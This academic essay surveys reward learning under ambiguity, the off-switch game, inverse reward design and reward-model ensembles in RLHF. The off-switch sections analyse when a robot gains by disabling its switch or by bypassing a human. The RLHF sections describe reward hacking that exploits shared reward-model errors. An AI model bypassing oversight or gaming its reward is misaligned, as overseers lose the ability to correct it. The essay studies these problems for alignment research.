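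Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. Bou and colleagues report that the logarithm of their volume measure was −196 with a single round and −897 with sequential rounds, at similar accuracy. If both runs used the same pairs, the approximation or the fitting procedure caused this difference, not the evidence.

A test that doesn't rely on the width of the posterior provides better evidence. The less toxic model was trained with a toxicity classifier, so the true reward is known. Fine-tuning the original model on the inferred reward from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as fine-tuning it on the classifier. Fine-tuning it on the reward from the first round led to repetitive, broken text. This is a conditional analysis with one fixed objective, and it shows that the inferred reward was useful for that objective in that setting.

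### Does it matter which reward the learner picks?

A learner that must return a single reward needs an inductive bias, a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. A prior can supply one, since the learner can return the most probable of those rewards. In the appendices to their paper, Skalse and Abate examine whether their verdicts would change if the analyst knew the learner's inductive bias.

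Theorem 77 proves that adding an inductive bias doesn't change the condition for tolerance. Suppose R1 and R2 produce the same data. The learner then returns the same reward, R_H, whichever of them is true. If g is what someone wants to compute from the reward, success in both cases requires g(R_H) = g(R1) and g(R_H) = g(R2), so g(R1) = g(R2). This is the original condition for tolerance.

Theorem 79 extends this to learners with the wrong behaviour model. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular error if every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one, for example because both order all policies the same way. Their definition also requires the learner to succeed when its model is right. All the rewards in each ambiguity class must then be equivalent, so it makes no difference which one the learner picks.

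Inductive bias can matter when the analyst measures errors by distance. If two rewards in a class are a distance δ apart, then by the triangle inequality any reward the learner returns is at least δ/2 from one of them. A good choice can reduce the largest error, but not below half the diameter of the class. Suppose a traveller chooses among a train, a coach and a flight, and always takes the train. The class has a diameter of about 0.87. A learner that returns a reward on which the coach is almost as good as the train could be wrong by nearly that much. One that returns a reward on which the coach and the flight are equally good has an error of at most 0.5, which is still large on a scale from 0 to 1.

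Skalse and Abate conclude that inductive bias would not change their results much, because most of the diameters they find are either zero or large. That seems right for the distances they use, but it may not hold for regret. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the same half-diameter bound but show that it can fail for regret-based losses, which need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality.

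Suppose an assistant knows only that the coach is one of a traveller's best options. The rewards that fit include one under which the coach is strictly best and one under which all options are equally good. If the assistant adopts the second, it may book any trip, which could be the worst choice for someone who strictly prefers the coach. If it adopts the first, it books the coach and has no regret under any reward that fits. Theorem 77 still holds if g is the full set of best options, because the assistant can't recover that set, but it only needs to know one of the best options to book a good trip.

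Lazzati and Metelli also object that tolerance treats small and large losses alike. In their example, three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one reward and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under another. The best action differs, so tolerance fails, but taking the first action loses at most Δ under either reward.

### What if the true reward is known to be reasonable?

Assuming that the true reward R* is ordinary, rather than a bizarre one with, say, a penalty of 900 for reaching a station, doesn't remove the problem in changed environments. Every ambiguity class has a diameter of 1 after the change, so by the triangle inequality even an ordinary R* is about 0.5 or more from some other member of its class. The learner could return that member instead, because it fits the same data.

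This argument covers the results on changed environments, but not every negative result. If a person acts optimally and the environment stays the same, some classes have a diameter of zero, so assumptions about R* could help. Skalse and Abate point out another exception, involving small errors in observed behaviour. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a tiny reward and its negative lead to almost the same behaviour, although they order policies in opposite ways. An analyst could rule out tiny rewards, but Theorem 84 shows that fixing the size of the reward isn't enough, because adding the same large shaping term to both makes them large while leaving the person almost indifferent.

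A restriction helps more if it applies to the learner as well as to R*. In the earlier example of potential shaping, suppose the traveller gets no reward for reaching the station, and the learner considers only reward functions with this property. Of the three reward functions, only R1 remains, and taking the train is still optimal under R1 after the discount factor changes.

Skalse and Abate prove that restricting the candidates in this way preserves their positive results and can remove some negative ones. For example, if every candidate rewards only one transition between states, no two of them differ by potential shaping, and the result on changed discount factors no longer applies. They caution that the learner may still be sensitive to errors in its model of the environment. With Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the learner can safely get the transition probabilities wrong only if the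 error affects behaviour in the same way as a change in the reliability parameter β.

Econometricians face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that such choices leave a potential undetermined, and describes two normalisations (extra constraints) that determine it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a simple member of the ambiguity class, the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses each action. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly if the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability.

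This normalisation is convenient while the environment stays the same, but it would predict behaviour poorly in a new one. Because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, every state has a value of zero under this reward once the bonus is included. The future then has no effect on what the person does, so the model predicts the old behaviour for any discount factor and any transition probabilities. An assistant that relied on it in a new city would recommend the traveller's old habits. In a new environment, a normalisation that was only a convention in the original one becomes a claim about what the person wants, and more data of the original kind can't test that claim.

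### A learner that is right 95% of the time

In their last extension, Skalse and Abate draw R* from a probability distribution and require the learner to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a set of likely rewards contains R* with at least that probability, and the learner returns a reward from this set whenever one fits. The learner then meets the requirement if its guarantee holds within the set. The likely rewards could be the simple ones or those that are zero in most situations, although assuming simplicity is risky. Skalse and Abate describe these results as preliminary.

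This is a much weaker requirement than the one in Theorem 77, which is still success for every R*. An example that isn't in their paper shows the difference. In the booking problem, suppose a traveller's records can't distinguish U1, the objective of a cheap trip, from U2, the objective of a quick one. U1 has a prior probability of 0.95 and U2 has 0.05. As before, the wrong trip has a regret of 10.

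| | Always returns U1 | Always returns U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both objectives? | No | No |
| Probability of being right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Expected regret | 0.5 | 9.5 |

By Theorem 77, the records aren't enough for either learner to serve every traveller correctly, and this would hold for any prior that gave both objectives some probability. Someone choosing between the two learners needs the expected regret, which depends heavily on the prior. So does the decision to gather more evidence, since with a prior of 0.95, asking the traveller isn't worth the delay.

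The claim that "inductive bias makes no difference" therefore holds for the guarantee but not for the average result. With δ = 0.05, the learner that returns U1 meets the probabilistic requirement if the set of likely rewards contains only U1.

The average also doesn't show who bears the errors. If the prior describes a population, the learner that returns U1 books the wrong trip for one traveller in 20 every time that person travels, and more records of the same kind won't help them.

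Those records also cannot show whether 0.95 was the right figure. The figure has to come from another source, such as a survey of other travellers, observations in another environment, or a judgement about what people usually want. If the true proportion were 0.5, the expected regret would be 5 instead of 0.5, and the learner would see nothing unusual in its data.

The taxi example shows how much can depend on this outside information. Suppose a bus is worth 6 in every city. In the first city a taxi is worth 5 on average, so the traveller should take the bus. In a second city, where taxis are on time 51% of the time, a taxi is worth 5 + 0.02k and is better only if k is above 50. If k has a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, the probability that the taxi is better is less than one in a million. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it is about 48%. The guarantee fails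 under both priors because some values of k above 50 fit the data, even though the bus is almost certainly the right choice under the first. The traveller can't tell from trips in the first city which prior is more accurate.

### Where a prior makes the most difference

Skalse and Abate expect inductive bias to matter mainly when diameters are small but not zero. This makes sense for a guarantee with a fixed limit on error. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a class has a diameter of 0.15. A learner that returns a reward at the edge of the class can exceed the limit, but one that returns a reward within 0.075 of every other member, if the class has one, will always stay within it. If the diameter is zero, every choice stays within the limit, and if the diameter is above 0.2, every choice exceeds it for some R*.

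For expected loss, by contrast, the prior matters more as the diameter grows. If a class contains two rewards a distance δ apart, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, returning the likelier one gives an expected error of 0.05δ, and returning the other gives 0.95δ. The difference is 0.9δ, so it is greatest when δ is too large for any inductive bias to secure the guarantee.

Restricting the candidate set can improve both the guarantee and the expected loss, provided that R* is in the restricted set. The guarantee holds for every reward left in the set, so a person whose objective was excluded has no guarantee. A prior that gives the excluded rewards a small probability instead may lead to the same choices, but it can't provide the same guarantee, because one of them could still be the true reward.

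## What is missed when the learner is modelled as knowing the objective?

In the framework of ambiguity classes, a learner gathers data, settles on one reward that fits, and then acts as if that reward were certainly right. Because it never acts while unsure, the framework cannot show what the learner might gain by asking a question or letting a person stop it. Assuming that the learner knows the true objective leaves out the same possible benefits. Measuring these benefits requires a model in which the learner has to act before it knows what the person wants.

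### A game in which both players earn the person's reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. A random draw from a prior fixes the starting state and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the current state, choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the prior.

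The robot's goal is to earn reward for the human, not to copy the human's desires. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should make coffee for that person rather than want coffee itself. The robot needs to carry only its posterior over θ from one step to the next.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

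When θ is 0.49, a human who considers only her own output makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the equilibrium, in which the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

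If the robot already knew θ, the human would have no reason to teach it, so a model with a fully informed robot cannot explain why people teach. The size of this omission varies. In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from watching the human, whether or not she teaches. The robot earns 50 on average if it sees nothing, 67.5 if it watches a human who considers only her own output, and about 67.8 if she also teaches, which is almost exactly what it would earn if it knew θ.

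Teaching also helped in simulations of a robot moving around a grid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random reward functions and compared two simulated humans, one that only maximised reward while demonstrating and one that also tried to make the demonstration informative. The robot had lower regret after the informative demonstrations. Its regret was lowest when it expected the human to make some mistakes, because a robot that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many different rewards. The simulated teacher knew which learning algorithm the robot used, which real people usually don't know.

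Uncertainty stops mattering once the robot can learn nothing more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that from then on, its best policy is to maximise the mean of the rewards it still considers possible. Eysenbach and colleagues' driving policy did this.

### The value of waiting for a decision

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) isolates the benefit of uncertainty in a much smaller game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where doing nothing is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

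Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Without waiting, the robot can therefore expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0) whatever U is, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive but could also be negative.

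For example, a booking assistant is about to buy a non-refundable ticket. It assigns probability 0.6 to the ticket being worth +3 to the traveller and 0.4 to it being worth −2. Buying it at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. If the assistant waits for approval, the traveller accepts a good ticket and rejects a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, which is 0.8 more than buying at once.

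Decision theorists call such a gain the value of information, which is the increase in expected payoff from learning something before choosing. Free information can't have a negative value, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Here, the human's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative.

An assistant that knows U gains nothing by asking, because its expectations are over a single value and both terms of the formula equal max(U, 0). If the human is rational and asking doesn't lower the payoff, it is indifferent between waiting and choosing for itself. If asking lowers the payoff even slightly, it chooses for itself. With a reduction of 0.1, the assistant that knows U never asks, while the uncertain one still gains 0.7. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in general that when communication lowers the payoff,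 a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

The robot gains from waiting for the human's decision only if it is uncertain about U, the utility of its action, and believes that the human's choice depends on U. If it believes instead that the human will leave it running with a fixed probability p, whatever U is, waiting is worth pE[U]. This is never more than the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0.

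The gain also depends on how uncertain the robot is. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the gain from waiting for a rational human is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.004. The robot's incentive to wait can therefore disappear as it learns more, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

### Fixing the truth without telling the robot

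These calculations average over U, but an analyst can also fix the true objective U without changing the robot's beliefs, and still account for the value of waiting. *The Off-Switch Game* already separates what the two players know, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the separation explicit by adding a player called Nature, which draws U from a known distribution. The table shows each possible draw separately.

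| | If U = +3 | If U = −2 | Average with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain assistant waits | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertain assistant buys at once | 3 | −2 | 1.0 |
| **Gain from waiting when uncertain** | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Assistant that knows U waits | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Assistant that knows U chooses for itself | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Gain from waiting when U is known** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

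If the ticket is worth +3, the uncertain assistant gains nothing by waiting, because it would have bought the right ticket anyway. If the ticket is worth −2, waiting saves 2. The average gain is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, the same as before. The analyst loses nothing by conditioning on the truth, provided that the model keeps the assistant's uncertainty and the analyst considers both cases.

The fixed truth also doesn't change what the assistant does. The assistant decides from its own belief, so it expects to gain 0.8 and waits whether the ticket is good or bad. An analyst who fixes U = +3 should predict that the assistant will wait and that waiting will turn out to be unnecessary. Predicting that it won't wait would mistakenly rely on information the assistant doesn't have.

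Putting a prior on U does not fix a model in which the assistant knows U. The gain in the last row is zero in both cases, so any weighted average is also zero. An uncertain assistant must choose before it learns U, so on its own it can expect at most max(E[U], 0) = 1.0. An assistant that knows U can choose differently in each case and can expect E[max(U, 0)] = 1.8. Assuming that the assistant knows U gives it the information it would otherwise have to get from the traveller.

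### When the person makes mistakes

A rational human never hurts the robot's performance by deciding, but a fallible one can. Let the traveller make the wrong decision with probability ε, whatever the ticket is worth. Waiting then has an expected value of

0.6 × 3 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 2 × ε = 1.8 − 2.6ε.

Buying at once is still worth 1.0, so the uncertain assistant should wait as long as ε is below about 0.31. The assistant that knows U should never wait if ε is above zero, because it can only lose by letting someone else decide. The main practical difference between the two is that uncertainty makes it worthwhile to accept correction from someone who is sometimes wrong.

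When the truth is held fixed and the error rate is 10%, waiting now loses 0.3 on average if the ticket is good and gains 1.8 if it is bad. Weighted by the assistant's beliefs about the ticket, the average gain is 0.54.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with Boltzmann noise. The human allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), where a higher β means a more reliable human. With β = 1, the traveller approves the good ticket about 95% of the time and the bad one about 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 1.62. When β falls below about 0.3, the assistant does better by buying at once.

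If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if these overrides had nothing to do with U. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human responds more strongly to U. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

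A robot can be too uncertain about the objective. In simulations where the robot received a noisy signal of U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at deciding what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

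Benavoli and colleagues simulated a robot that learns from a person's choices. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot saw 30 noisy preferences and chose whether to implement a new option, keep the existing one or defer. A robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. The theory already implies this, so the simulation doesn't provide independent evidence for it. Robots that kept a posterior sometimes deferred, and three ways of computing the posterior gave similar decisions. That similarity is the more useful result, because it suggests that a rough posterior can preserve much of the incentive to defer.

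All of this assumes that the human knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human when each knows something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

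| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person cannot tell whether it has legacy or modern code. On version 1.0 the average payoff from allowing the code is −1, so the person refuses, and on version 2.0 it is +2, so the person agrees. The pair's average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. But the assistant then sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the person would have wanted to stop.

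Waiting here loses the benefit of what the assistant knows. The formula for Δ leaves out this loss because it assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, always waiting is among the best policies. When each knows something the other doesn't, the effect of information is hard to predict, and giving the human more of it can make the assistant wait less often.

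### A written reward as evidence

The off-switch game shows why uncertainty about the objective could improve a learner's behaviour. Whether it does in a less stylised task depends on how the learner acquires that uncertainty and how it uses it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, presents uncertainty about goals as a way to give a system an incentive to accept oversight and to avoid unintended side effects.

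*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of the second use. Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In this approach, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward rather than as its definition. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if following it in the training environment leads to behaviour that scores well on the true reward, and it uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over true rewards.

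In the experiments, a simulated robot crossed a grid to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. Since the training map had no lava, penalising lava in the reward made no difference to behaviour in training, so the robot's beliefs about lava came from its prior.

In the simplest tests, the robot received a direct indicator of each terrain. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and a linear model learnt to predict it from 1,000 samples of these three terrains. In both versions, the uncertain robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward instead depended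 on a classifier that sorted each square into one of the three known terrains, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

These experiments fix one true reward and measure how often the robot enters lava, so they analyse an uncertain learner conditional on that reward. They support keeping uncertainty in the learner, but the robot also needed to use that uncertainty cautiously. Because it could not ask about lava, maximising expected reward would have meant acting on the mean reward and ignoring the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled rewards from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst reward in the sample.

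A small example separates the effect of uncertainty from that of risk aversion. A robot can cross an unfamiliar patch, which is equally likely to give a reward of +10 or −10, or take a detour, which gives −1. Crossing has an expected reward of 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. If the robot can first ask what the patch is worth, and asking reduces its reward by 0.5, it can cross when the answer is +10 and take the detour otherwise. Its expected reward is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward asks. When asking is possible, uncertainty therefore leads to careful behaviour without any aversion to risk.

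Planning for the worst case has its own drawbacks. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Adding a constant to the features of every option can also change the robot's plan, though it would make no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward. To deal with this, they measured rewards relative to a baseline. Of the three baselines they tried, the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best, probably because the training and test maps were so similar.

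### Uncertain reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the language model to score highly on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of responses. If the training exploits errors in the reward model, the score can keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. A standard reward model gives each response a single score without indicating how reliable it is.

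The simplest way to add uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of this approach. The policy can train on the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these three rules are closely related. They replace an uncertain reward r with the single number

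−t log E[exp(−r/t)],

where t is a positive number and a smaller t means more caution. When t is very large, this is the average score, and as t approaches zero, it becomes the lowest. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2t), which is the average minus a penalty.

If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the average is 0.6. The formula gives about 0.18 with t = 1 and about −0.84, close to the lowest score, with t = 0.1. The variance is 0.64, so the version for normal distributions gives −2.6 when t = 0.1. This is far below the lowest score of −1, so the normal approximation can be misleading when t is small.

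Uncertainty does not automatically make a Bayesian learner cautious. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule with the opposite sign, t log E[exp(r/t)], from a common Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning. With t = 1, it scores the same response at about 0.81, which is above the average. The caution in the first formula comes from an imagined adversary that makes low rewards more probable, with a penalty that grows as it departs from the learner's beliefs.

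There is also reason to doubt that a penalty helps. While the language model trains against a fixed set of reward models, it receives no new evidence about what people want. So if the average score were the correct posterior mean, maximising it would give the highest expected reward, by the same argument that applies to the robot once its human has stopped teaching. Averaging can still help by cancelling errors that the models don't share. A penalty helps if the average is not the correct posterior mean because the scores are too high where the reward models disagree.

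Calibration therefore matters, because the disagreement has to track actual errors. With only five models, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance if the scores are normally distributed, according to Hahami and colleagues. Their work is theoretical, so it clarifies what each rule assumes but does not show which works best.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty from a single model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution of rewards for each response and subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from the lowest reward that a bounded error in the model's weights would allow. The penalty grows when a response's internal features differ from those of responses generated before reinforcement learning, because the reward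 model has less evidence about such responses.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the prior into the reward model. The reward is a sum of products of two sets of non-negative factors, one describing the response and the other describing how much each factor matters in general. Gamma priors push most of these numbers towards zero, so only a few factors affect any score. The paper reports that the model substantially reduces over-optimisation and is more robust on unfamiliar data.

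The result is encouraging for Bayesian reward models, but it doesn't isolate the value of uncertainty, because the model also has a new inductive bias, a preference for few factors. This preference can remove a spurious influence such as response length. But if length and quality always rise together in the comparisons, the model could keep length and discard quality.

### Why reward models that agree can still be wrong

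Ensembles of reward models have reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both generalised better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalised best. But some forms of reward hacking persisted in both because all the members made similar errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise attributes the limits of ensembles to a lack of information about responses unlike the training data.

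Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this failure mathematically. In a simple version of their model, each of J reward models makes an error with two independent parts: a shared error c, which is the same for all of them, and an individual error u. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

If the shared error c and each model's individual error both have a variance of 1, the average error of five reward models has a variance of 1.2, and that of a hundred has a variance of 1.01. Adding models averages out the individual errors but does not reduce the shared one. The shared error also has no effect on disagreement, so a penalty for disagreement would not respond to it. If Var(c) rises from 1 to 4, the expected disagreement among five models stays at 0.8 while the variance of their average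 error rises from 1.2 to 4.2.

If every reward model in an ensemble overrates long responses by the same amount, the ensemble produces the same scores as accurate models would if people really did value length that much. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Agreement within an ensemble, like a shrinking posterior, can therefore suggest certainty about a question that the data don't settle.

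Errors that reward models share do more harm when a system searches over more responses. Suppose a system generates K responses and picks the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected loss of quality, compared with picking the best of the K, is at most 2√(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the average error. The bound assumes that this error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. With v = 1, the bound is about 4.7 for 16 responses and 6.7 for 256. Actual losses may be much smaller, but adding reward models cannot reduce v below the variance of the shared error.

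Shared errors also make an ensemble less useful for deciding when to ask for help. A learner gains most from a question when the answer could change its decision, but disagreement between reward models doesn't identify those questions if all the models make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

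Finding the error that the reward models share requires an outside measure of quality, which will usually contain errors of its own. An analyst with only one such measure cannot distinguish its noise from the shared error. A second measure solves this if the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. The analyst can then estimate the reward models' errors against each measure separately, and the covariance between the two sets of estimates removes the noise. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of measures, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model, because two closely related language models may well make the same mistakes.

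## Can the utilities of different candidate objectives be averaged?

Someone who averages payoffs over several objectives assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same under each. A person's preferences don't settle whether this is true, because even a complete record of how they rank trips, and gambles between trips, fixes their utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. U2 and 3·U2 therefore describe the same traveller, but they give different averages when combined with U1.

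### Tripling one candidate's payoffs

In the booking example, suppose the traveller wants the cheap trip with probability p = 0.2. The table compares the averages before and after tripling every payoff under U2, the objective of a quick trip.

| Action | U1 | U2 | 3·U2 | Average with U2 | Average with 3·U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (cheap trip) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a2 (quick trip) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 8 | 24 |
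| hedge | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 15.6 |
| ask first | 9 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 23.4 |

The best action switches from asking to a2, although the assistant's beliefs and the traveller's possible preferences have not changed. With the original payoffs, asking is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. After the tripling, asking beats a2 when 9p + 27(1 − p) > 30(1 − p), or p > 0.25, and it beats a1 when 9p + 27(1 − p) > 10p, or p below about 0.96.

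Adding a constant to one candidate's utilities, by contrast, does not change the ranking of actions. For example, adding 100 to every payoff under U2 raises the average of every action by the same amount, 100(1 − p).

### The trade-off between probability and scale

Let p_i be the probability of candidate i and U_i its utility function. The average payoff of an action a is

Σ p_i U_i(a).

If each U_i is multiplied by a positive number c_i and p_i is divided by the same number, each product p_i U_i(a) stays the same, and so does the sum. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total multiplies every average by the same positive number, so the order of the actions doesn't change.

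For example, an assistant that gives the quick trip a probability of 0.8 with the original payoffs makes the same choices as one that gives it a probability of 4/7 (about 0.57) with U2 tripled. An observer who sees only these choices can work out the product of each candidate's probability and scale, relative to the others, but not the probability or scale separately.

If the two kinds of traveller behave differently, an assistant that is 80% sure of U2 will predict the traveller's behaviour differently from one that is 57% sure. The probabilities therefore have a meaning apart from the scale of the utilities, but they determine what the assistant should do only once that scale is fixed.

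A wrong scale has the same effect on decisions as a wrong prior. In the earlier example, starting from even odds, booking the cheap trip became as good as asking once the assistant had seen two night coach trips. With U2 tripled, it has to see three. If the records can't distinguish U1 from U2, no number of observations can compensate for the wrong scale.

### People who are unsure of their own future tastes

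Economists met this problem when they studied people who are uncertain about what they themselves will want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered someone who chooses a set of options now and picks one option from it later. If she strictly prefers a ticket that allows either the coach or the train to a ticket for one of them alone, she behaves as though she doesn't know which she will want. Kreps showed that under weak conditions, such choices look like those of a person who values a menu M at

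V(M) = Σ q_s × max U_s(b),

where s is a possible future taste, q_s is its probability, and the maximum is over the options b in M.

Many different sets of tastes can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of a person choosing among menus of three dishes who always prefers a longer menu. Three possible tastes, each with one favourite dish and a tie between the other two, would explain all her choices, but so would three possible tastes with no ties.

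Their solution is to let menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers the first dish and a coin flip between the second and third, and someone adds a coin flip between the first and second. The addition is worthless under the tastes with ties, but it raises the value of the menu from 4.5 to 5 under one version of the tastes without ties, so her choice distinguishes the two. Dekel and colleagues prove that choices among such menus determine which tastes she considers possible, provided every future taste follows the standard axioms for choices between lotteries.

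They also allow for someone who would rather not have an option, such as a traveller who fears a taxi will tempt her. When the value of a menu is a weighted sum over tastes, her choices show which tastes she wants to accommodate and which she wants to guard against, but they still don't show how probable each taste is. Dekel and colleagues call the probabilities "meaningless" in this setting because rescaling the utilities can always change them.

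Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, shows that replacing each probability q_s with any other positive probability r_s and multiplying U_s by q_s/r_s leaves the value of every menu unchanged. He then shows how outside events can remove this freedom to rescale. Suppose a traveller buys tickets that offer different options in busy and quiet weeks, and the probability of a busy week is known. Her choices show that the product of probability and scale for wanting a quick trip is twice as large in busy weeks as in quiet ones, while the product for wanting a cheap trip is half as large. If the scales are the same in both kinds of week, they cancel, leaving ratios of probabilities. Since the probabilities must add up to 1 in each kind of week, she wants a quick trip with probability 2/3 in busy weeks and 1/3 in quiet ones.

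This argument depends on the assumption that a busy week makes her more likely to want a quick trip without making her want it more intensely. Sadowski's results imply that this assumption doesn't restrict her choices among tickets, so those choices can't test it. The method also fails if the probabilities are the same in both kinds of week, because the ratios are then all 1.

Another way to get the probabilities is from later behaviour. If a traveller ends up wanting quick trips a fifth of the time, expects this, and is indifferent between committing to a cheap trip and committing to a quick one, then the difference between the trips must matter four times as much to her when she wants a quick one as when she wants a cheap one. Sadowski mentions a model by Ahn and Sarver (2013) that links choices of menus to the frequency of later choices. An assistant could use this approach only with someone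 who predicts her own tastes well.

### Giving every candidate the same range

Moral philosophers study a closely related problem, which is how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. One approach is to choose the action with the highest expected value across theories, weighting each theory by how much one believes it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* where the theories are comparable. But a theory's ranking of actions and gambles over them determines its numerical values only up to scale and an added constant, so the ranking alone doesn't show how a difference in value under one theory compares with a difference under another.

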